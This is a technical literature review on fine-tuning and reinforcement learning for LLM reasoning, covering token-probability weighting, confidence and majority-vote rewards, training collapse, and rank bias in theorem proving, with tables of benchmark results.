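The large gains in mathematics come mostly from ignoring the least probable tokens. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the ordinary loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2. The average score rose from 17.00 to 32.04 percent, almost the same as the 32.75 they got from weighting by probability. When they ranked all tokens in the training set by their probability before training, the bottom tenth accounted for most of the harm from the ordinary loss. Training on only the top tenth gave the best results.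 They conclude that improbable tokens act mainly as noise for a model that is already strong in the subject.

The result for the top tenth is odd if fine-tuning is seen as teaching, because those tokens already had probabilities close to 1 and the gradient from each was close to zero. A model that improves greatly from such training probably learns little mathematics from it and instead becomes more consistent at what it could already do, such as setting out a solution and finishing with a readable answer.

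"Noise" here means only that leaving the tokens out raised average accuracy. A token can be improbable because it is a mistake, because the writer picked one of many acceptable words, or because it begins a valid approach that the model seldom takes. A probability threshold discards all three kinds. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens the DFT-trained model rated least probable were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. Most improbable tokens are therefore probably matters of wording. But this finding is little evidence about the few that change the course of a proof, and losing those would barely affect average accuracy on problems that the model can also solve in its usual way.

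In medicine, much of what a model can learn is in the improbable tokens. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions using only half of the tokens, ranked by their probability under the untrained model. Training on the less probable half gave an average of 35.68 percent, compared with 33.37 for training on all tokens. Training on the more probable half gave 30.59, slightly worse than the 31.40 the model scored with no training.

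Entropy can identify one kind of harmless improbable token, the kind that is improbable because several options are about equally good. *LP-SFT* (2026), a paper on keeping plausible alternatives during fine-tuning, describes evidence that next-token entropies cluster near the logarithms of small whole numbers, as expected if the model often splits its probability about evenly between two or three options. If it splits its probability evenly among six good tokens, each gets about 0.17, and a threshold of 0.2 discards whichever one the writer chose. Wang and colleagues avoid this by scoring each reference token by the total probability of all tokens that are no more likely than it, and keeping those that score at least 0.5. Each of the six equal options scores 1 and is kept.

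When the model puts 0.95 on one token and 0.05 on another, the second token's probability is the same whether it is a mistake or the start of a clever argument. No function of the model's next-token probabilities can therefore distinguish the two cases. That takes outside information, such as a checked result.

Researchers also disagree about how to treat high-entropy tokens. *SED-SFT* (2026) argues that the ordinary loss pushes a model toward the one demonstrated path, and encourages diversity only where reasoning could branch. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) instead excludes tokens with high entropy and high divergence from the imitation. In its case study, both the ordinary loss and DFT raised probabilities along the whole demonstrated solution. Giving high-entropy tokens more weight does not seem to be enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Entropy-Adaptive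 Fine-Tuning, which does this, averaged 23.06 percent, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning at 23.54 percent.

### Did coverage fall?

Average accuracy can rise while a model loses the ability to solve some problems. Hu and colleagues' paper has the most useful figures on this because it compares DFT and its successors under one setup. Avg@8 is the average accuracy of eight samples, Pass@8 is pass@k for k = 8, and Maj@8 is the accuracy of a majority vote. All three are percentages averaged over the five mathematics benchmarks.

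| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: Avg@8 | Pass@8 | Maj@8 | Qwen3-8B-Base: Avg@8 | Pass@8 | Maj@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.72 | 61.08 | 44.08 | 42.69 | 63.31 | 52.81 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.86 | 57.54 | 42.18 | 36.41 | 56.29 | 42.16 |
| DFT | 35.93 | 49.81 | 38.02 | 42.14 | 58.47 | 45.79 |
| DFT with KL anchor | 36.49 | 55.99 | 43.14 | 43.84 | 58.68 | 51.57 |
| Frozen weights (PriFT) | 38.68 | 59.80 | 46.18 | 48.63 | 65.96 | 53.53 |
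| Frozen weights with known answer (SPFT) | 42.73 | 64.69 | 51.12 | 47.80 | 64.89 | 54.52 |

DFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy by 2 points but lowered its Pass@8 by 11. The model's errors also became more uniform. Voting among eight samples added over 10 points to the untrained model's accuracy but only 2 points to the DFT model's, as happens when samples repeat the same mistakes. The plots of token entropy agree with this, though Hu and colleagues print no values for them. Entropy fell sharply under DFT, stayed comparatively high under ordinary fine-tuning, and was in between under SPFT.

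Ordinary fine-tuning also reduced coverage, as measured by Pass@8, for both models in the table, and the drop for Qwen3-8B-Base was larger than with DFT. Hu and colleagues tested four models in all. DFT's Pass@8 was lower than the untrained model's for three of the four, and lower than ordinary fine-tuning's for three of the four. Pass@8 does not count distinct solution methods, so the loss of unusual reasoning could be larger or smaller than the drop in Pass@8.

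A narrower model also gains less from later reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained their fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B-Base further, with rewards based on checking the answers. Before this stage, average accuracy was 36.36 percent with DFT and 23.22 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Afterwards, DFT was behind, with 39.63 percent against 42.67, and its Pass@16 was 59.40 against 70.24. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT stayed 3 points ahead in average accuracy but was 2 points behind in Pass@16.

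### Anchors, frozen weights and known answers

Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to a feedback loop. A token that gains probability also gains weight, so its next update is larger, and training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on medical text. They sorted tokens into five equal groups by starting probability and followed each group through DFT training. The typical probability soon approached 1 in the top groups and moved toward zero in the lowest groups, even though every token came from a reference answer. Ordinary fine-tuning caused a weaker form of the same drift.

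Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning, adds to DFT a KL penalty for moving away from the model as it was before fine-tuning. With 10,000 medical examples, it averaged 42.03 percent, against 29.19 for DFT alone. In mathematics, with 100,000 examples, it reached 30.50, against 26.04 for DFT and 19.15 for the ordinary loss. The penalty is not enough by itself, since ordinary fine-tuning with the same kind of penalty scored 30.95 on the medical tests.

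Suppose the data always show the same token at some point, and a rival token starts with probability b. DFT pushes the rival's logit down by p × q, where p and q are the current probabilities of the demonstrated token and the rival. The anchor, a penalty with coefficient λ, pushes it up by λ(b − q). The two balance when q = λb/(p + λ). Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.05, for which p ends at 0.95 or higher, so the rival keeps about a twentieth of its starting probability. A rival that began at 20 percent would end at about 1 percent, whereas without the anchor it would fall toward zero.

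*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Writer used this combination to fine-tune an open model with 744 billion parameters for office tasks that involve tools. To generate the training text, a model attempted each task with a hint about strategy in its prompt, and a judge model decided which attempts to keep. The published scores do not show what the weighting contributed, because they compare the commercial product with models that differ from it in much more than the loss.

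Writer's version computes the penalty only at the demonstrated token, with a coefficient of 0.1. If training follows the published formula and nothing else moves the token, the upward pull is proportional to the token's probability p and the penalty to 0.1 × (1 − b/p), where b is here the demonstrated token's own starting probability. A token that starts at 0.01 stops rising at about 0.011. Any token that starts below 0.025 also stalls, while tokens that start above that can rise toward 1. Updates to shared parameters could carry a token past the point where it stalls. Still, the steps that were likely only because of the hint are the ones the model most needs to learn, and some of them will start below 0.025.

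PriFT breaks the feedback loop by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the model made before fine-tuning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Wang and colleagues found that this one change to DFT raised average accuracy from 35.89 to 39.65 percent and Pass@16 from 53.86 to 68.62, compared with a Pass@16 of 64.12 before fine-tuning. The version that scores each token by the total probability of all less likely tokens reached 40.67 and 69.60. The benefit shrank substantially when Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the frozen copy on as few as 2,000 examples.

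The frozen copy still gives an unfamiliar step little weight throughout training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that important tokens may have low starting probabilities in subjects that pretraining covered poorly, and that the weighting can then suppress what the model needs to learn. The good Pass@16 therefore shows that PriFT preserves and strengthens what the model could already do, but it is weaker evidence that the model learns reasoning it seldom produced before.

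Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning (SPFT), Hu and colleagues' own method, also uses a frozen copy but gives it the correct final answer, so a surprising step gains weight if it makes that answer easier to predict. Of the three remedies, only SPFT can in principle distinguish a useful but unexpected step from a mistake. It scored best on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but PriFT scored slightly higher on Qwen3-8B-Base in both Avg@8 and Pass@8. For programming problems, giving the frozen copy a short summary of the algorithm worked better than giving it the complete reference program, with averages of 59.70 and 57.70 percent respectively. Hu and colleagues suggest that the full program makes the frozen copy assign high probability to routine code, which draws weight away from the decisions that matter.

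### Choosing improbable solutions on purpose

Mu and colleagues did the reverse of likelihood weighting, selecting whole solutions instead of weighting individual tokens. They started from 2.6 million mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and kept the nearly 2 million with correct final answers. From these they chose 50,000 with high perplexity under the model they were about to train. For comparison, they trained the same models on the 50,000 solutions with the lowest perplexity and on 50,000 chosen at random. The table gives averages over six benchmarks in percent, with k equal to 64 or 128.

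| Training solutions | 1.5B model: Pass@1 | Pass@k | 7B model: Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 18.1 | 59.1 | 30.4 | 69.8 |
| Random | 20.2 | 64.0 | 35.7 | 76.6 |
| High perplexity, correct | 26.2 | 69.0 | 38.8 | 80.6 |

Preferring typical solutions gave the worst accuracy and coverage. For the 1.5B model, preferring improbable solutions still beat random selection after reinforcement learning, with 28.4 percent against 22.7 in Pass@1 and 68.2 against 62.9 in Pass@k. For the 7B model, the lead in Pass@k shrank to less than a point.

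Mu and colleagues' method also selects for longer solutions, but length explains little of the result. Among low-perplexity solutions, long ones did only slightly better than the rest. The selection centers on a chosen perplexity and includes some easier solutions. This mixture beat every narrow band of high perplexity they tried, so the most improbable text is not always the best.

This need not contradict the finding that improbable tokens are noise, because DFT sets the weight of each token within a given solution, while Mu and colleagues choose which solutions to train on. Most tokens in a solution with a perplexity of 2.5 could still be routine, for example if four in five had a probability of 0.95 and the fifth had a probability of about 0.013. The training also differed, since Li and colleagues took improbable tokens from NuminaMath solutions, whereas Mu and colleagues used long solutions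 from a strong model, checked the answers and went through the data six times. Improbable tokens seem to be worth learning when there is good reason to trust them and enough training for the model to learn them.

An earlier filter falls between these two. In *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024) had Llama3-8B write 15 answers to each question and kept those that agreed with the majority. They then computed each answer's loss under the model and compared it with the average loss on a small set of human-written solutions. They measured distance from that average as a ratio, so for grade-school arithmetic, where the human average was 2.06, losses of 1.03 and 4.12 were equally far from it. They discarded the fifth of the answers farthest from the human average, whether too surprising or too predictable.

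Average accuracy over six tests was 34.0 percent with majority voting alone and 40.4 percent with the filter added, the same as with a separately trained reward model. Jiang and colleagues also tried using the ratio directly as a training weight, which gives more probable answers more weight, much like self-likelihood weighting. Average accuracy with that version was only 34.2 percent. They attributed this to their crude estimate of the ratio, which was good enough for ranking answers but too noisy for weighting them.

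For arithmetic questions, they compared the discarded extremes with the answers closest to the human average. The correct answers farthest from that average were repetitive, skipped essential steps or reached the right number through faulty logic. In these cases, filtering by likelihood removed bad reasoning that a check of the final answer would have missed. But a sound, unfamiliar argument could be just as far from the average, and the filter would discard it too. When they repeated the cycle of generating, filtering and training, accuracy still declined, though more slowly than with a filter in which the model grades its own answers.

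## Experiments that reward confidence or agreement

Loss weighting and filtering change how much a model learns from a given set of texts. When reinforcement learning uses a confidence score as the reward, the model instead writes new answers at every step, and the scores change as the model does. A preference for likely text can therefore keep strengthening as long as training continues. Several groups trained models this way in 2025 and at first got large gains in accuracy.

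### The rewards as formulas

For an answer of T tokens, let p_t be the likelihood of token t, H_t the entropy of the model's prediction at that step, and V the vocabulary size.

| Reward | Formula | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T | RLSC |
| Average log-probability | (log p_1 + … + log p_T) / T | EM-RL |
| Negative token entropy | −(H_1 + … + H_T) / T | EM-RL, RENT |
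| Self-certainty | Average of −log(V × p) over all V tokens at all T steps | Intuitor |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | TTRL, SRT |

*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) derives the sequence-probability reward from voting. The reward's average over a model's answers, the sum of p(y)², is the chance that two independent answers are identical. The reward is therefore an extreme form of voting, in which two solutions that differ by a single word count as votes for different answers.

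Self-certainty resembles entropy, but the two can rank predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. One prediction gives 0.9 to one token and 0.033 to each of the others. Another gives about 0.5 to each of two tokens and 0.00005 to each of the remaining two. The entropies are 0.43 and 0.69, so a reward for low entropy is higher for the first prediction. The self-certainty scores are 1.19 and 3.91, so a self-certainty reward is higher for the second. In a real vocabulary, nearly all of the self-certainty average comes from tokens the model would almost never write. A model can therefore raise its self-certainty without choosing among several good continuations, which may help explain why this reward does less damage in long runs.

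### Early gains

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with negative entropy as the only reward (EM-RL). It matched or outperformed models trained on 60,000 labeled examples with GRPO or RLOO, a similar algorithm. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the same kind of reward, under the name RENT, on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the correctness check in GRPO with self-certainty and called the method Intuitor. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduced EMPO, the method that groups answers by meaning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

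| Method | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLSC | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 51.4 | 72.6 |
| RENT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| RENT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| GRPO with majority votes | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| GRPO with true answers | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 63.6 |
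| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics average | 33.7 | 51.6 |

Zhao and colleagues trained the three Qwen2.5-3B models on the same 7,500 mathematics problems. On MATH500, the model trained with votes did as well as the one trained with true answers, and the one trained with self-certainty scored slightly lower. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, training with self-certainty raised accuracy from 9.3 to 15.3 percent, while the model trained with true answers ended at 8.5 percent.

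TTRL seems to do more than make a model repeat its majority answers. If it did only that, a single sample after training could at best match a vote before training. He and colleagues found that a vote among 1,024 samples from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8 percent of the time, while a single sample after TTRL was right 68.1 percent of the time. They say the test was AIME 2024, but this is doubtful because their figures give 33.2 percent for a two-sample vote, which on average is no better than one sample, and Li and colleagues measured 13.3 percent for the same model on that competition. On any test, repeating the original majority answers could not produce such a gain, so training on some questions probably changed the model's answers to others.

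The RLSC result is hard to attribute to its reward. Li and colleagues recommend adding a constant, for example 0.1, to each answer's weight. Solutions of several hundred tokens have likelihoods far below 0.1, so the constant gives every sampled solution practically the same weight. Their pseudocode also computes the loss at the sampling temperature, so the samples come from the same distribution that the update changes. Equal weights then give an expected gradient of zero, as in the argument by Sumit and colleagues, and any gain in such a run must come from something else, such as the optimizer or the limit on answer length. The gain is also unremarkable for this model, since Karan and Du got 69.0 percent on MATH500 by lowering the temperature, without further training.

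### How much of the gain is formatting

Benchmark grading programs mark a right answer wrong if they can't find it in the expected format. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore trained the same six models with a reward for correct formatting alone. On the four benchmarks where the models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers, the entropy reward beat the format reward in 22 of 24 comparisons. On the fifth, GSM8K, which had separate training questions, it did so in 3 of 6. Most of the models already did well on GSM8K, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

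Random rewards are another useful control. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2 percent on the five benchmarks before training, 52.8 with either the format reward or rewards assigned by coin flip, and 57.7 with the entropy reward. So about a third of the entropy reward's gain can be obtained without any information about confidence. TTRL averaged 55.9, and the entropy reward's lead over it comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems.

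Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated formatting from reasoning by counting right answers in any format. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems with three confidence rewards, and accuracy generally peaked at around 20 steps. These are the counts of right answers for Qwen2.5-3B on 496 problems of MATH500:

| Training steps | Right and correctly formatted | Right in any format |
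|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The early gain comes entirely from formatting, because the total number of right answers had fallen by two. The paper gives 235 as the total at step 40, but its breakdown adds up to 261. The paper seems to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers, so the real decline is 30 answers rather than 56.

Zhang and colleagues blame the decline on the loss of transitional words such as "but", "wait" and "because". A model often has high entropy where it could write one of these words, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. They argue that the model at first hesitates less, then becomes too quick to accept its first idea. This would matter for unusual reasoning, since a model uses "but" and "wait" to switch from its first approach to another. In training with self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell from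 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps for Qwen3-1.7B.

But the timing fits the argument poorly. For Qwen2.5-3B, the frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.004 in the first 20 steps, when the number of right answers barely changed. It then fell only to 0.003 in the next 20 steps, when 28 right answers disappeared. An experiment that kept the words while training continued would be a better test than these correlations.

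Instruction-tuned models gained little in this study. The larger gains in RENT may not contradict this, because Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on different problems, and in the one RENT comparison that also used different problems, five of the six models gained about one percentage point or less. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in various proportions, then trained each mixture with self-certainty. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.489 or more improved, while those at 0.436 or less hardly improved. Formatting could also explain this, because an instruction-tuned model has already learned how to present an answer.

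### The rise and fall

The most thorough test of whether the gains last comes from He and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. One run based the reward on majority votes and another on the true answers. They tested both models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with 32 samples per problem.

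Early in training, the model rewarded for agreement was as accurate as the one trained on true answers, and sometimes more accurate. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. He et al. also tracked reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that received the same reward they would have received if scored against the true answer. This fell too, so the votes were no longer a useful guide to correctness.

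Next, He and colleagues varied the temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of rollouts and the KL penalty for five rewards. With majority voting, updating on one sample at a time caused collapse within 20 steps. More rollouts should make a vote more reliable, but they made training less stable. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole epoch. When they combined all the settings that had helped, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

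They conclude that tuning changes when collapse happens, but not whether it happens. The KL tests support this only weakly, because the coefficient was 0.005. With full optimization against a fixed reference model, a penalty that small still lets a reward of 1 multiply the odds of the winning answer by e^200. It could hardly have prevented collapse. A penalty hundreds of times stronger might have, though it might also have prevented the early gain.

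Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, found the same pattern with a larger model and a different algorithm. Their method, SRT, trains a model on its own majority votes. They applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using RLOO and 32 rollouts per problem. On two easier problem sets, SRT reached about the same peak accuracy as training on true answers. On DAPO, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. When accuracy collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped.

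### Three ways to fail

The rewards fail differently because a different kind of bad text can raise each one. Suppose a model assigns a likelihood of 0.9 to each token of a 50-token answer. The probability reward is 0.0052 and the average log-probability reward is −0.105. If the model then adds 450 tokens of repetition, each with likelihood 0.999, the probability reward falls to 0.0033, but the average log-probability reward rises to −0.011.

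He and colleagues observed something close to this. When the reward was sequence probability, answers became extremely short. When it was average log-probability or negative token entropy, the model filled its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict once the repetition has begun. Dividing by length removes the preference for short answers but lets the model raise its reward by padding.

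Self-certainty and majority voting led to a slower decline. Voting rewards a model for giving the same final answer every time, and the easiest way to do that is to ignore the question. It doesn't reward short or repetitive text. After collapse, Shafayat and colleagues' model wrote nearly random tokens, with very high entropy, followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

### One problem at a time

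Averages over thousands of problems do not show whether training corrects a model's answers or only makes the model more certain of the answers it already gives. He et al. therefore trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH500 problems for 100 epochs, with average log-probability as the reward. They checked whether each copy's answer under greedy decoding was correct before and after training.

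That answer went from wrong to right in 2 of the 25 cases and from right to wrong in 1. In the other 22, the model kept its right or wrong answer and became more certain of it. The outcome depended on whether the most confident of the eight rollouts was usually right. In the two corrected cases, the most confident rollout was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. In the case that got worse, the most confident rollout alternated between right and wrong.

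These runs also help explain why training on problems whose top-scoring samples were mostly wrong corrected the model's answers to two other problems. Training on those two directly had also corrected them. The model's most confident samples for both were already right, so anything that made it generally more decisive could have corrected its answers, even if it learned no mathematics from the wrong samples. Two problems chosen for this property are weak evidence of how often such transfer helps. The same general change would probably do harm on a problem where the model is confident in a wrong answer.

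### Small training sets and wrong majorities

Collapse depends strongly on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained a model with majority votes on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The model saw each problem 600 times in the 32-problem run and about 38 times in the 512-problem run. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

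They then made the small set as misleading as they could, choosing 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and had over 40 percent of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used in training was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose.

He et al. suggest that a small training set causes localized overfitting, in which the model memorizes a few answers and its general behavior stays intact. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. Localized overfitting can explain why accuracy did not collapse, but not why it rose on other problems. A purely local change would not have affected accuracy on those problems, so part of the update must have been general.

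A simpler explanation is that training on a small set soon stops, because GRPO gets no signal from a problem once all its rollouts agree. Shafayat and colleagues propose this as the reason their own runs on small test sets stayed stable. The model would get the early, general benefits, such as better formatting and fewer stray tokens, and the signal would run out before the damage began. Even wrong majority answers would produce these benefits, much as random rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on the same 32 problems with a format reward or a random reward would test this explanation.

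Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation for the threshold. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and has one parameter for each question, plus a shared parameter that moves all its answers toward yes or no. With three votes per question, the average push toward yes is p(1−p)(2p−1), where p is the probability of yes.

If half the questions have p = 0.6 and half have p = 0.4, the pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so the shared parameter does not move. If chance then raises both probabilities by 0.02, the pushes become +0.057 and −0.039, so the shared parameter moves further toward yes and the imbalance grows. If the questions instead start at 0.95 and 0.05 and both rise by 0.01, the pushes are +0.035 and −0.050, which corrects the imbalance. The imbalance grows when the favored answer starts with a probability below about 0.79 and shrinks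 when it starts above that.

With N questions, each question's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, while every question contributes to the shared parameter. If there are few questions, the model becomes confident about each one before the shared imbalance has grown much, but if there are many, the imbalance grows first and the model ends up giving one answer to everything. Ding estimates the critical number of questions as ln(1/δ) / (λ²G), where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, and G is larger for models that start out less certain.

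In one set of simulations the threshold was about 536 questions. This is close to He and colleagues' figures, but the match means little because Ding chose the value of λ. A small Transformer trained to compare sums of digits provides better evidence. It collapsed more often when it had more training problems and when its starting predictions were less confident. When Ding changed its output so that a shared shift cancelled out, it never collapsed, and restoring a shared shift brought collapse back. Forecasts of which runs would collapse were right in 71 percent of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, and one setup that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Nobody has yet measured this shared direction in a large language model.

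### Is collapse inevitable?

Some of He and colleagues' own runs do not fit the claim that every method eventually collapses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on long solutions from a stronger model, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout majority-vote training on DAPO-17k. The plain Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy dropped to nearly zero by step 200, and Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Self-certainty with a KL penalty also avoided collapse within the run, but brought little improvement. The runs that avoided collapse might have collapsed later, so the results show only that the time to collapse varies widely.

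The larger models tested collapsed sooner than the smaller ones. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up errors in the votes faster. They tested only two pairs of models, none above 8 billion parameters, so the trend could easily fail to hold for much larger ones.

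He and colleagues use this variation as a diagnostic. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 percent. They measured it for seven models and compared it with how much each model gained from ordinary reinforcement learning on true answers. Models that collapsed later generally gained more, and the measure predicted gains at least as well as pass@k did. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and testing them all took 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them on true answers. They say the measure needs no true answers, but its definition requires them, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the one a true answer would have given. A version without labels would need another sign of collapse, such as a sudden rise in agreement.

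Several changes to the procedure delay or prevent collapse, at least for the length of the tests. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training when accuracy peaked on a labeled 1 percent of DAPO, which was also close to the best stopping point for their other tests. They also tried using the original model's majority votes as fixed labels. Training then stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy, probably because the stored labels differ from question to question, so a model that gives every question the same answer no longer earns a high reward.

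Training on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse for three epochs. Shafayat and colleagues could find these problems without labels by choosing the ones with the strongest majorities. This agrees with Ding's analysis, in which questions the model answers confidently resist a shared shift. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* describes a related filter for EMPO that removes questions whose answers vary too much to be reliable and questions the model already answers consistently. Ding tried rewarding a balanced overall mix of answers. This worked in the simulations, but the Transformer's accuracy still fell to chance, and its answers were balanced but unrelated to the task.

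### Rewarding novelty as well as agreement

Preventing collapse does not by itself preserve unusual reasoning. Most of these studies measure single-sample accuracy, reward, entropy and answer length. They seldom report pass@k, and they do not sort correct solutions by method, so an early rise in accuracy does not show whether rare correct methods survived. Shafayat and colleagues found a hint of narrowing when they trained on small test sets. Accuracy remained high, but they read the outputs and found that the model had settled on a single response to nearly every problem. They do not say whether it still reached that response by several methods.

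In principle, voting should suppress unusual routes less than rewards based on token probabilities do, because all routes to the winning answer keep their relative proportions under the majority-vote theorem. But with only eight rollouts, a rare route usually doesn't appear, so voting protects it less.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) introduces EVOL-RL, a method meant to protect variety directly. It divides the rollouts by whether they agree with the majority answer. Within each group, it then gives more credit to solutions that differ from the others, as measured by embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). An entropy term keeps the rollouts varied, and a looser limit on upward updates lets rare solutions with high rewards gain probability faster. According to the paper, earlier label-free training lowered the chance that at least one of several samples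 is right, and EVOL-RL reverses this decline while keeping alternative reasoning paths.

Novelty counts only within a group, so an unusual route to the majority answer can earn more than a standard one, whereas self-likelihood weighting favors the standard route. Novelty does not protect a correct route to a minority answer from the vote. The method also depends on which differences the embeddings capture. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that standard measures of textual distance often count new phrasing as a new approach. If embeddings do the same, a model could earn the novelty reward by rewording one familiar argument.

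## Experiments in which answers are checked

When a program checks every answer, confident mistakes get no reward, which removes the main danger of intrinsic rewards. The reward also doesn't depend on likelihood, so unusual correct reasoning should become more likely in the same proportion as common correct reasoning. In small models it often doesn't, and this shortfall becomes visible when a model gets hundreds of attempts at each problem.

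### How equal rewards can favor the likely route

GRPO learns only from the rollouts it samples. The update raises the probability of the correct rollouts in the sample, and because probabilities must add up to 1, a correct route missing from the sample becomes less likely. Suppose a usual correct route has probability 0.3, an unusual correct route has 0.03 and wrong answers have the other 0.67. If only the usual route turns up among the correct rollouts, a fully optimized round with a KL penalty of strength 1 raises it to 0.54 and lowers the unusual one to 0.02. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this selection bias and proves that, of two correct answers, the one with the higher starting probability is at least as likely to gain probability.

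They also prove a "reinforcement bias", meaning that a correct answer's gain is proportional to its starting probability. This is less worrying than it sounds, because proportional gains don't change the ratio between the two routes. If one rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the other from 0.03 to 0.06, the first is still ten times as likely as the second.

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) describe another mechanism, which operates even with unlimited samples. They consider a model with one adjustable logit per answer. A gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. In the example the average reward is 0.33, so the usual route's logit rises by 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.20 units and the unusual route's by 0.03 × 0.67 = 0.02. Many such small steps produce the path below, where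 the last column gives the probability the unusual route would have if both correct routes had grown by the same factor.

| Accuracy | Usual correct route | Unusual correct route | Unusual route with equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| 90% | 0.878 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| 99% | 0.982 | 0.008 | 0.090 |

The unusual route gains a little probability while there are plenty of wrong answers to displace, then loses most of its probability to the usual one. The objective rewards both routes equally, but gradient steps favor the usual one. A language model has no separate logit for each complete answer, so the numbers are only illustrative. He, Fried and Welleck suspected that the optimizer caused the rank bias they found, and the numbers help show how it could.

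### Rank bias in theorem proving

Formal proof is a good test for this effect because Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so lucky guesses don't count. He, Fried and Welleck trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which already had some skill at writing Lean proofs, in one pass through about 9,600 theorems. They tested it on 200 others.

They measured rank bias on the first 800 training theorems. For each of the 32 probability ranks, they computed the share of valid proofs that had become more probable by the end of training. They used this yes-or-no measure because the probability ratios contained extreme outliers. The same bias appeared in a toy task in which a small network chose among 128 actions, so it isn't limited to language or to Lean. The ranking uses the probability of the whole proof, which falls with length, so some of the lowest-ranked proofs may be long rather than unusual.

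The practical harm depends on the number of attempts. Suppose training raises the probability of solving a theorem by a fifth. If that probability was 1 in 2, pass@1 rises from 50 to 60 percent, while pass@512 was already practically 100 percent. If it was 1 in 512, pass@1 hardly moves, but pass@512 rises from 63 to 70 percent. Gains at 512 attempts therefore have to come from theorems that the model proves about once in 512 tries, and rank bias disfavors those proofs. The results matched this reasoning. Ordinary GRPO clearly improved the success rate for 1 to 16 attempts, but with enough attempts the starting model did better, a reversal known as the pass@k crossover.

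### Paying more for unlikely proofs

He, Fried and Welleck's main remedy, the unlikeliness reward, is

r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G),

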